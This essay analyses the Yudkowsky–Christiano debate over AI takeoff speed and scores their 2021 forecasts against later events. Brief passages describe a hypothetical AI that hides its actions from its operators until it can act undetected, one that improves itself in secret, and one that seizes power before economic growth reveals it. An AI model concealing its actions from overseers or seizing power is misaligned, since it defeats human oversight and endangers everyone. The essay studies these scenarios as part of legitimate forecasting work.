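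In 2021, Yudkowsky had already separated the question of speed from the question of whether everyone dies. He imagined crude AI doubling the world economy over four years, as Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires, and wrote that everyone would still die when a more powerful system followed. According to a Lawfare review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave some questions unsettled, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI is built. The book's central claim therefore doesn't show whether he still expects the change to take a month or an hour.

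## Christiano's model: why acceleration would be visible for years

Christiano also expects an intelligence explosion. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he described growth that keeps accelerating and wrote that the main disagreement was about the period before anyone builds a superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky pictures a fairly normal world in which one project suddenly pulls far ahead, while Christiano thinks weaker AI systems will already have changed the world radically by then and most people will probably be alarmed.

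### A slightly worse AI comes first

The essay's basic argument is short:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because a worse version is easier to build.
2. The slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power.
3. AI will therefore transform the world before an incredibly intelligent AI exists.

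The same reasoning applies to the slightly worse AI, which would have a slightly worse predecessor of its own. Growth would therefore spend some time at 30% a year on its way from 3% to 3,000%.

Christiano also argues from financial incentives. If a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone else could almost certainly have raised $5 billion to train an AI that would merely transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. A government seeking a decisive military advantage faces the same problem, because a rival could have gained a large advantage earlier by spending less.

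Yudkowsky accepts the first premise and rejects the second. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he gives the example of an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to be caught. An AI that could hide everything might act at once, even if it came only two hours later. A small gain in ability could therefore lead to a sudden change in behaviour. But such a sudden catastrophe could also come at the end of a long, visible acceleration, so the example doesn't show that the acceleration would be short.

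The essay also answers a worry that follows from Amdahl's law. If people do the last 1% of the research and everything else is very fast, removing them could make the whole process many times faster overnight. Christiano thinks that by the time people leave a process completely, they will be improving its output only modestly. A company whose AI systems spend most of their time waiting for a human reviewer has good reason to accept slightly worse automated reviews long before they are perfect. The argument fails if a law or a cautious board requires human review and then drops the requirement all at once.

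The name "slow takeoff" is confusing, because Christiano uses it for a scenario in which AI has large effects sooner. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people will misread "slow" as a forecast that powerful AI is far away, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Yudkowsky objected that the effects come sooner only relative to the date when superintelligence becomes possible, and he thinks people who expect a slow takeoff usually put that date later.

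### When AI overtakes human researchers

Christiano's argument is about when AI starts to contribute more to AI progress than people do. He asked Yudkowsky why this would happen when AI can double its own capability in ten seconds, rather than when it can do so in a year, roughly the human pace. He compared the ten-second view to predicting that human culture would overtake biological evolution only once culture had become infinitely fast. The obvious prediction is that culture takes over when it is as fast as evolution.

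Suppose human researchers double the capability of AI every year. An AI that would need ten years to double its own capability adds little to their work. As they improve it, the time it would need falls to five years, then two, then one, when it contributes as much as the researchers do. Together they then complete the next doubling in about six months. For the first AI-driven doubling to take ten seconds, AI would have to go from contributing almost nothing to working about three million times as fast as people, with no noticeable time in between.

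*Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky*, the transcript of a further conversation that month with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, contains a more precise version of the argument. Christiano guessed that the time an AI would take to foom, if people left it to improve itself, halves every year as hardware and software get better. He and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to foom in two years would come before one able to foom in two hours, but disagreed about whether it would come more than two years before. If it does, the slower AI could finish before the faster one exists, and people would have two years to watch it happen. At Christiano's rate of halving, the gap between the two AIs would be about 13 years.

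Yudkowsky thinks there is a threshold below which an AI never fooms. He said GPT-3 would not foom even if it had a billion times as long to think. Christiano agreed about GPT-3, which would just go on producing one web page after another. Cotra suggested that they differed over what happens at the threshold, with Yudkowsky expecting the time to foom to drop from infinity to something quite short, and Christiano expecting it to drop to something very long and then keep falling. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

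In Yudkowsky's chain-reaction model of foom, acceleration may or may not be visible for years beforehand. With human researchers supplying improvements from outside, a multiplication factor of 0.5 doubles the effect of their work, which is the milestone Christiano has in mind. The process becomes self-sustaining at a factor of 1. If the factor takes three years to rise from 0.5 to 1, AI noticeably speeds up research for three years before any foom, but if it takes a week, nobody has time to notice the speedup.

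Christiano's evidence that the acceleration would take years comes from other trends. For example, the computing power needed to train an image classifier to a given accuracy had been taking a little over a year to halve, and he expected the computing power needed for a foom to fall more slowly. No one had plotted a comparable trend for self-improvement, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could. He asked what would go on the vertical axis, and when in prehistory hominid intelligence had been "exactly as fast as evolutionary optimization". Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls, and how quickly the quality of the output rises for a fixed budget. Yudkowsky thought the first would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important.

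The difficulty of measurement makes the crossover argument hard to use for prediction, but doesn't refute it, because one speed can overtake another even if nobody has a good way to measure them. It also means that AI's contribution could rise abruptly on the measure that matters while rising smoothly on all the measures people track.

### Twelve months, six months, three months

In the first conversation, Christiano described AI taking over AI research while doubling times fell from 12 months to six and then three. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, the whole sequence ends after two years. After each doubling, the time left equals the length of that doubling.

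| Doubling | Length | Gain so far | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 2× | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4× | 6 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 8× | 3 months |
| 4 | 6½ weeks | 16× | 6½ weeks |
| 5 | 23 days | 32× | 23 days |
| 6 | 11 days | 64× | 11 days |
| 7 | 6 days | 128× | 6 days |
| 10 | 17 hours | About 1,000× | 17 hours |
| 20 | 1 minute | About 1,000,000× | 1 minute |

Every doubling shorter than a week falls in roughly the last eleven days. An observer who measured only from that point would report a takeoff as fast as anything Yudkowsky has described, but AI would already be 64 times as capable as at the start, and people would have had almost two years to notice the acceleration. In practice, the doublings would stop getting shorter at some point, because each pass round the loop takes some minimum time.

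The amount of warning also depends on what happens before AI takes over from human researchers. In the conversation with Cotra, Christiano described a sequence in which each doubling takes a year until AI takes over, after which doublings take six months, three months and so on. All of the acceleration then happens after the takeover, within one year. Christiano called this the most extreme fast takeoff that seemed plausible to him. It assumes that AI substitutes for human researchers and that earlier systems had no effect on the physical economy. He accepted that a late surge of human investment could make the first doubling shorter than a year.

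He thought this version unlikely because people and AI systems complement each other. A researcher with a good AI assistant gets more done than the two would separately, so progress should speed up well before AI could do the research alone. The crossover argument is a good reason to doubt a takeoff lasting an hour or a month, but by itself it implies only about a year of visible acceleration. A longer period depends on weaker systems being useful.

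### The four-year test

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the 3–4% he quoted in 2021. He expects the same pattern at other scales, with an eight-year doubling (about 9% a year) coming before a two-year doubling (about 41%).

A simple case shows what the result depends on. Suppose people produce the same amount every year, which we can call 1. AI produces an amount *a*, which multiplies by a fixed factor *g* each year, and total output is the sum of the two. Output doubles over the coming year if:

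1 + ga = 2(1 + a)

This first happens when a = 1/(g − 2). The takeoff is slow if total output at that point, 1 + a, is at least twice what it was four years earlier, 1 + a/g⁴.

| Yearly growth factor of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins, relative to human output | Rise in total output over the previous four years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Never begins | – | No one-year doubling |
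| 2.5 | 200% | 185% | Slow |
| 3 | 100% | 98% | Borderline |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | Fast |
| 10 | 12.5% | 12% | Fast |

If AI output triples each year, it goes from 100% to 300% of human output during the first one-year doubling of total output. Over the four years before that, total output falls just short of doubling. If human output also grew by half a percent a year, the takeoff would count as slow. If AI output quadruples each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only half as much as people do, and four years earlier AI output was negligible.

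AI output grows smoothly in every row of the table. A takeoff can therefore fail the test without a jump, because AI grows quickly from a small base. So even if Christiano is right that progress will be continuous, takeoff may not be slow by his own definition.

He seems to have accepted this. In a later comment, he raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, with nearly all of it in worlds close to the boundary between fast and slow. He gave less than 10% to anything like a sudden leap. He thought output from general AI was then growing more than threefold a year, which in the simple case would mean a fast takeoff, but he expected complementarity to slow the transition. For instance, AI might do the short tasks in a project while people do the long ones. Together they would raise total output years before AI could replace anyone. He gave this effect alone perhaps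 a 30% chance of making the takeoff clearly slow. One critic replied that the human share of the work would soon become a bottleneck, so complementarity would be too small to matter.

The result also depends on how one values research. Christiano told Cotra and Yudkowsky that by the time AI takes over its own improvement, computer hardware and software might make up 10–20% of world output. He said alien accountants visiting Earth would value those companies at more than 80% of the total, because they would see what the research was about to produce. The same takeoff could therefore fail the test on official figures but pass it if research were valued by what it was about to produce.

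### How often technology jumps

Christiano first appeals to history, where he thinks large effects nearly always follow somewhat smaller ones. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for exceptions. It measured each jump by how many extra years of progress at the old rate it represented. If a quantity had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, that would be 100 years of progress in five, or a 95-year discontinuity.

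The group examined 38 trends, such as bridge lengths, explosive power and chess ratings. Twenty of them contained at least one discontinuity, meaning more than ten years of progress at once. The group counted 88 discontinuities from 63 separate events, but in many cases the earlier trend was too irregular to show what normal progress would have been. Only ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and they affected 12 of the 38 trends (32%). The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its writer guessed that a third of these would survive closer study, leaving four in 50 (8%).

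Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- the first intercontinental missile
- a high-temperature superconductor

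Several of these jumps were in things few people needed. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years. The first cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were a jump of roughly 7,000 years of progress in energy per kilogram, but at first brought no clear progress in destruction per dollar. These cases fit Christiano's expectation that people trying hard to improve something valuable will improve it in small steps.

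The flight and the missile are better examples for Yudkowsky. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed made no difference to Atlantic crossings until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. In 1919 the record speed for a crossing then rose about fourfold at once. Smooth progress in range and speed had produced a jump in a useful service. Grace points out that anyone following the trends in rocketry could have predicted the missile's jump, so such a threshold doesn't have to surprise people.

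The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Christiano expects the economy to grow hyperbolically, so a change that others would call a break from the past could look normal to him.

In estimates of world output, AI Impacts found only two apparent exceptions to the four-year pattern, both before 3000 BC. The industrial revolution fit the pattern. This record favours Christiano's rule, but the evidence is thin, because the figures for prehistory are rough guesses and there have been only two or three great accelerations to test the rule on. Farming, one of the largest, appears to have broken it.

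AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers reasons why AI might be an exception to the low general rate of discontinuities in technological progress. One is that a company can copy a finished AI onto huge numbers of machines at once, though the same is true of any software, and a new audio player changes little because every machine already has one that is slightly worse. Another is the self-improvement loop. According to the page, positive feedback is common and rarely goes far or fast enough to dominate, but quantitative models that implied very fast growth would make the argument from self-improvement strong. Such models now exist, and estimates of the returns parameter r lie on both sides of the threshold for acceleration. Even an accelerating loop need not produce a discontinuity, since each step can be only a little faster than the one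 before. The historical rate of jumps is evidence against a sudden breakthrough in design, but much weaker evidence about how steeply a smooth loop might accelerate.

### The Wright Flyer and the bomb

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexamples are the first working versions of inventions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 Flyer, but he says these were not planes that flew 80% slower. An hour before the first nuclear reactor, there was a nearly critical version that had no practical use. He expects the first AI able to foom to resemble these machines, and expects people to look back and find precursors that had changed nothing.

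Christiano replied that the Flyer had to become much better before it mattered. Few people worked on aeroplanes in 1903 because early ones were not worth much. As aeroplanes became valuable, more people worked on them and progress grew steadier. Grace's figures support this. The Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, so even if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ocean liners.

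Yudkowsky also asked whether Christiano would dismiss the atomic bomb, since nuclear weapons surely looked like business as usual on some graph. Christiano found the bomb harder to dismiss and called it further along the spectrum than almost anything else. But the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that made about 35% of the world's munitions. He thought it would have taken a few more years, and tens of billions more, before the bombs provided significantly more destruction or deterrence per dollar.

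Grace lists four features that might explain why nuclear weapons jumped so far. They used a new source of energy, a huge increase in spending paid for them, scientists learned that they were possible only after they were already worth building, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass. Spending on AI research has also increased, and in Yudkowsky's model it also has a critical mass. The late discovery fits less well, since people have been discussing self-improving AI since 1965, though researchers could still discover late which method makes it work.

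### Unshared secrets

Yudkowsky bases what may be his best objection on that possibility. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", things that people could find out but few yet know. Yudkowsky argues that Christiano's forecast requires a world without secrets about how to build general AI. In that world, no one spends $1 billion on the decisive method before someone else has spent $100 million on it. All the main competitors know which path works and how profitable it will be, and they already invest as much in it as it warrants.

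Yudkowsky thinks technology seldom develops that way. In 1903, the world was spending large sums on ways to travel, but very little on the kind of work the Wrights were doing. The world could likewise spend a trillion dollars on AI research without producing anything similar to one unusual prototype. He also doubts that investors would find the prototype first, because vaccine factories were not ready when Covid-19 arrived, although they would have been worth a fortune.

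He allows that some industries fit Christiano's description. In chipmaking, many firms have pursued a known goal through small, steady improvements, and AI might develop the same way. Even in chipmaking, he notes, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had a lead that its rivals could not match. He objects that Christiano treats steady progress by many firms as the normal case without showing that AI will fit it.

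Christiano came closest to an answer when he distinguished innovations from industries. An innovation can come from a few people with an odd idea, but it usually starts small and becomes more like an industry as it grows. He thought deep learning was already well along this path, because each new design contributed less compared with building bigger models, and more people could see the way forward. He agreed that individual projects would often make sudden leaps when someone found a missing trick, but he thought the leading projects would rarely do so because they had already tried the easy tricks.

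Heavy investment makes it harder for a cheap method to stay hidden, but the effect depends on how widely the money is spread. If nearly all of it goes into one family of methods, the total is a poor measure of how thoroughly anyone has searched elsewhere. Christiano accepted a related limit, saying his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending jumped in a single year from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion, because competitors would not have had time to find the easy gains.

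### Whether output figures would show it

Yudkowsky also expects world output to stay on trend until the end, even if AI becomes useful, because regulators and institutions block most improvements. A car that drives itself correctly in 99% of situations is nearly worthless on ordinary roads. It could be valuable in a new city built for such cars, but no one has permission to build one. In his view, slightly clever AI adds little to the economy, and large gains come only when AI is clever enough to get around the rules altogether.

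Christiano and Cotra answered that explosive growth would start with chips, data centres, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and the factories that make them, rather than in heavily regulated industries like housing and healthcare. Fewer rules would hinder the adoption of better methods there. Christiano also thought it improbable that every country would refuse to build such things.

Yudkowsky conceded part of this, saying that if AI could speed up the whole cycle of chip manufacture, with no other bottlenecks, that would be a much more important part of a foom than he usually imagined. But he pointed out that total output might barely change. If chipmaking and related work are 2.5% of the world economy and they quadruple, world output rises by only 7.5%. Christiano's test would then show nothing unusual, even though the supply of computing power had changed enormously.

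Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked on AI Impacts' study of economic doublings, thinks output is the wrong measure, partly because it might not accelerate until after the point of no return. He cares most about that point, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI can take years to spread through the economy and raise output, and new technologies such as the electric dynamo have sometimes slowed growth at first while businesses reorganised. An AI trying to seize power has to overcome only its opponents, which could happen sooner.

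Kokotajlo's historical parallel is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled much of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and controlled the oceans, but growth in world output did not pick up strongly until around 1850. Christiano has compared a slow takeoff to the industrial revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Kokotajlo replies that, on this comparison, the equivalent of the conquests would come before the acceleration in growth.

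The two measures can also conflict in the other direction. If AI products take several years to reach the market, output might jump only after a long period in which everyone could see AI improving. Kokotajlo would call that takeoff slow, even though it fails the four-year test. He would judge a takeoff by conditions before the point of no return: whether there have been smaller accidents to learn from, whether the people in charge understand the risk, how varied the AI systems are, how many groups hold power, and how strange the world has become.

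Kokotajlo reports that Christiano was not persuaded. Christiano still expected output to accelerate first, because AI products would take far less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so companies could use each version for months or years before a much better one arrived. That is plausible for software that customers can start using the same day, but less so for new factories and mines, both of which Christiano's fastest-growing industries need.

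## The predictions the two men made and how they turned out

In September 2021, Christiano offered to put bets about AI in 2025 on the record. He was tired of hearing Yudkowsky say that systems such as AlphaGo had taken believers in smooth progress by surprise. Several conversations that autumn produced only one clear forecast with a number from both men. The rest of the record is mostly Christiano's predictions, some with figures, and Yudkowsky's comments on how much each outcome would surprise him.

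### Why they found so few bets

Both men extend existing trends to forecast ordinary years, and their forecasts differ mainly in the last stretch before superintelligence. Christiano suggested betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in a year. Christiano could win that bet as soon as the figures came out, but as he told Yudkowsky, "you don't get to win until doom". In Yudkowsky's model, the events that would favour him, such as an AI hitting on the core of general intelligence, come shortly before everyone dies. Yudkowsky said that in some sad scenarios there would be a tiny benefit in Christiano declaring him right six months before the end.

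Yudkowsky also spread his expectations widely. Soon after OpenAI released Codex, a model that writes code, he said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it improved dramatically within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He offered to bet against any detailed forecast of Christiano's by taking "literally anything else but that". Christiano wanted to bet on a single threshold, with each of them taking one side, but they never agreed on one.

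Money was also an awkward measure. Besides his point about regulation, Yudkowsky noted that competition can keep a company's income low even when its product is very valuable. He later listed events that seemed more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, including competent programmers earning $10 million a year and someone spending $10 trillion to train one model. But Christiano didn't expect the first, and he expected the second only after people had faced the main danger from AI.

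Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what existing results showed. In November 2021, they argued about EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play. By one outside estimate, an efficient version of DeepMind's MuZero would have needed about four times as many frames to do as well. Yudkowsky thought that a jump of this size, in what he considered the central line of AI research, contradicted Christiano's view. Christiano replied that few people had worked on the problem, and that gains of fourfold, twofold and fourfold in successive years were unremarkable.

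Hanson said his view would be seriously challenged if big AI applications came from clever insights in uncrowded fields. The largest applications since then, chatbots and coding agents, came from large language models, which well-funded companies were already competing to build. This fits Hanson's expectation better than Yudkowsky's picture of an odd prototype at the edge of the field.

### Coding revenue, investment and chips

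Christiano expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming a great deal before any catastrophe. He guessed that Codex would quickly reach some value below $10 million a year and then double every year. At that rate, a value of $10 million in 2022 would have grown to $80 million in 2025 and $1 billion around 2029.

Revenue grew much faster than that. Anthropic announced in *Anthropic acquires Bun as Claude Code reaches $1B milestone* (2025) that its coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year six months after its public release. Christiano was right that assistants would improve through many versions and become very useful, but the growth rate he predicted was far too low. Yudkowsky had said that if he bet on any product's income jumping, he would choose a lightly regulated one like Codex. He gets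 a little credit for this, because he had also allowed for five years of stagnation.

Christiano predicted investment better than Yudkowsky did. In 2021, he estimated that the world spent roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected investment to reach "something more like trillions" by the time AI was automating AI research, largely in the hope of future profit, and thought revenues would probably be in the trillions too. In *Yudkowsky and Christiano*, Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought investment would grow that fast only if AI could make huge profits that regulators failed to block.

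Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). They had spent about $410 billion in 2025. They and Oracle had also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

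These sums are mostly for buildings and chips rather than research, and AI revenues are not yet in the trillions, so the forecast has come only partly true. But spending is much closer to what Christiano described than to what Yudkowsky thought his model allowed. It has also grown without the sudden one-year leap that Christiano said would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. This does not rule out the sudden end Yudkowsky expected, because he also allowed that a trillion-dollar field could miss the decisive prototype.

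Christiano's forecast about Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has been wrong so far. He said that Nvidia sold its chips at ten times their cost and "can't maintain that markup". He expected competition to make computing cheaper over the following years. In the quarter when the two men spoke, Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was about 65% (*NVIDIA Announces Financial Results for Third Quarter Fiscal 2022*, 2021). It was 74.8% in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026).

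These margins correspond to average prices of about 2.9 and 4 times production cost. They cover all of Nvidia's products, so they can't confirm Christiano's tenfold figure, but the overall markup has widened. Quarterly revenue rose from $7.1 billion to $115.8 billion, $107.6 billion of which came from data centres. The company expects a slightly lower margin of 71–72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

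Yudkowsky asked how Nvidia could keep such a lead in a world that worked as Christiano described. Five years later, the question is harder to answer, because rivals have had a financial incentive of hundreds of billions of dollars to catch up. But he declined to make a counter-prediction, so he can't claim to have forecast the result.

### World growth of 10% a year

Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any AI catastrophe, though perhaps too late to be a useful warning. Yudkowsky thought political opposition would make this hard. It was possible under his model, but he said that 10% growth clearly caused by AI, and not by a rebound from a pandemic, would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario.

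In 2022, Christiano put a 25% chance on four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. He also suggested a bet that Yudkowsky could win slightly before the end if, for example, output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before.

No such acceleration has appeared. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government estimate reported in Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world would have to grow by about 12% for world growth to reach 10%. Spending on AI infrastructure contributed to US growth, but there is little sign yet that AI is making the whole economy more productive. Output per hour was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business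 productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026).

Both models allow for this, because Yudkowsky expects growth to stay on trend until the end and Christiano's forecast has many years left to run. The longer AI keeps improving without a rise in growth, the better Yudkowsky's model looks.

Other people have since made a growth bet with a firm deadline, described in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (MacAskill, Albanie and colleagues, 2026). Three people staked $60,000 against $240,000 that American output per person, adjusted for inflation, will rise by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The bet is fair if the chance of this is 20%. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

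This bet would not settle the argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Someone who expects growth to stay ordinary until everyone suddenly dies could bet against fast growth, but would collect only if people were still alive in early 2034.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. In November 2021, Christiano thought an AI able to win gold was well over five years away, and he put the chance of one by the end of 2025 at less than 4%. A reader pointed out that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put it at about 8%. Yudkowsky doubled that figure and said at least 16%.

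Christiano then looked through ten years of past papers. He noticed that four correct answers out of six were sometimes enough for gold, and that an AI would have four attempts between 2022 and 2025, one of which might have an easy paper. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he raised his estimate for gold to 8% and gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem on any of the four papers. The two figures later caused some confusion, and he explained on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had moved to 8% for gold after checking the problems and medal thresholds.

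In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems. Both models scored 35 points out of 42 (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*), which was just enough for gold. OpenAI's model kept to the contest's time limits, used no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to the announcement quoted in *openai claims imo gold medal*. Christiano confirmed that the forecast had come true.

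The exam was easy, as he had worried it might be. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems that AI solved were rated between 5 and 25, and only one other exam since 2000 had five problems that easy. The sixth was rated 50, and no AI found even the right answer, let alone a proof.

Christiano's 4% event therefore did not happen in 2025, and by his rules it had not happened in 2024 either. A Google DeepMind system solved problem 6 in 2024 but failed on problem 3, which counted as the hardest under his rules because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

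One can score the forecasts by comparing the probabilities that the two men gave to what actually happened. Yudkowsky gave gold twice the probability that Christiano did, and a factor of two is one bit:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky could therefore lose seven bets at these odds for every one he won and still come out slightly ahead.

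| Forecast | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Did it happen? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | Yes | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| Hardest problem solved by 2025 | 4% | No figure | No | None |
| All six problems solved, if an AI wins gold | 20% | No figure (Christiano guessed 50%) | No | None |

The last row shows the closest they came to betting on whether AI would jump straight past human level. If Yudkowsky had accepted the 50% that Christiano attributed to him, Christiano would have won back log₂(0.8 / 0.5), or about two-thirds of a bit.

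Taken at face value, one bit of evidence means that someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano first put this in the body of his post, then moved it to a footnote when a reader objected that neither man had put much work into the question. Both had also thought gold unlikely.

### Why the medal says more about how soon than how fast

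Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his estimate of the chance of powerful AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%.

The first change makes sense because AI reached a difficult milestone earlier than he had expected, so later milestones may come early too. His reason for the second was that an early gold would suggest that progress depends more on social facts and engineering effort than on the slow growth of models, so a burst of effort could lead to sudden progress.

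The way the medal was won supports this reason less than he might have expected. The winners were language models from companies already spending heavily on them, and Epoch AI judged their results a modest improvement on what earlier models could do, mainly in reliability. The date alone is weak evidence of speed, because an AI that had improved steadily from a higher starting point could have won gold in the same month as one whose progress had suddenly sped up.

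Christiano had also warned that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had worked on theorem proving. The result does affect the speed question indirectly, because if powerful AI arrives sooner, world output has fewer years to double beforehand, and a takeoff is less likely to pass his four-year test.

### Mathematics and the human range

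In 2021, Christiano predicted that AI would "move slowly through the human range on many tasks". He thought Yudkowsky's view implied that AI would go quickly from much worse than people to much better, but he wasn't sure they could find a way to bet on the difference. Mathematics has since become a good test case.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took longer than the contest allows. A gold-medal score followed a year later. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Alpöge had found the proof with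 the company's AI, Claude. The proof came in a form that a computer can check, and the community that maintains the checking language certified it the next day.

The Riemann proof came 28 months after the silver medal and 16 months after the gold. These figures understate the time AI spent in the human range, because a silver medallist is already far better at mathematics than almost everyone. In early 2022, an OpenAI system could solve many problems from American school contests and two from past Olympiads. Counting from then, AI took nearly five years to cross the human range.

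The end point is uncertain too. Alpöge guided the approach until late in the work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". One proof, however famous, also doesn't show that AI is better than the best mathematicians at everything they do.

OpenAI's 2025 announcement measured progress by how long problems take the best people. That time had risen over successive tests from about 0.1 minutes a problem to 1, then 10, then 100 at the Olympiad. A comment on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* estimated that the hardest research problems would take 100 to 1,000 times as long as Olympiad problems, which would be roughly one to ten months of full-time work. The Riemann hypothesis had resisted mathematicians for 167 years, so by this measure AI covered at least that remaining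 gap in the 16 months after winning gold.

On Christiano's model, this looks like gradual progress. Anyone could watch AI win silver, then gold, before it solved a great open problem. The Olympiad models scored just enough for gold, not a perfect score. Christiano had predicted that once AI caught up with people in a field, it would take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as useful.

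Under Yudkowsky's model, the relevant fact is how far AI advanced. It went from matching a gifted teenager at mathematics to solving the field's most famous problem, a difference that seems vast to people, in less time than most students take to finish a degree. Meanwhile the economy grew at a fairly ordinary pace, which is what Yudkowsky would expect if research systems run far ahead of their practical effects. Christiano can accept this too, since he had said that a gold medal might come well before any massive economic impact.

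The timing is closer to Christiano's prediction than to a jump lasting weeks, but 28 months is faster than "slowly" suggests. Yudkowsky's prediction of a month or an hour applies to an AI that has crossed the threshold of self-improvement. People still directed most of the research that produced these mathematical systems, so the systems' progress doesn't test whether such a threshold exists. Mathematics is also one of the fields where quick feedback helps AI most, so AI will probably take longer to cross the human range in other fields.

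## How the debate has been summarised, and where the summaries mislead

The debate is usually summarised as "days" against "years", but the two words describe different periods. "Days" fairly summarises what Yudkowsky said in 2008, when he defined a fast takeoff as weeks or hours. "Years" fits the visible acceleration that Christiano expects before the final period, which neither man expects to be slow.

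The 2021 transcript also contains some very short times that are easy to misread. Christiano's essay had described the fast view as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that growth would stay at about 5% until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", and would never reach 3,000%. The three seconds are how long people take to die, and the AI could have spent weeks improving itself in secret first. His mention of "a few days" refers to an AI consuming the solar system.

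Christiano introduced the "10 seconds" in the transcript as part of his crossover argument, to make the idea of AI overtaking human researchers so late look absurd. Yudkowsky neither proposed nor adopted the figure. He replied that he was not sure he could translate "is roughly as fast as the humans" into his own terms.

Christiano did not object to short fooms as such. He said that if the system that ends the world can foom in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could foom in a month, and that one would have foomed first. The doubling times in his sequence also shrink to days if the sequence continues. "Days" and "years" seem to describe how long the final stretch to superintelligence would last, but neither man estimated that in this exchange.

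### Scott Alexander's account

Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* is much easier to follow than the transcript, partly because he retells several blog posts and chat logs as if they were one conversation. He is careful about how long a foom might take, but some of his other summaries are less reliable.

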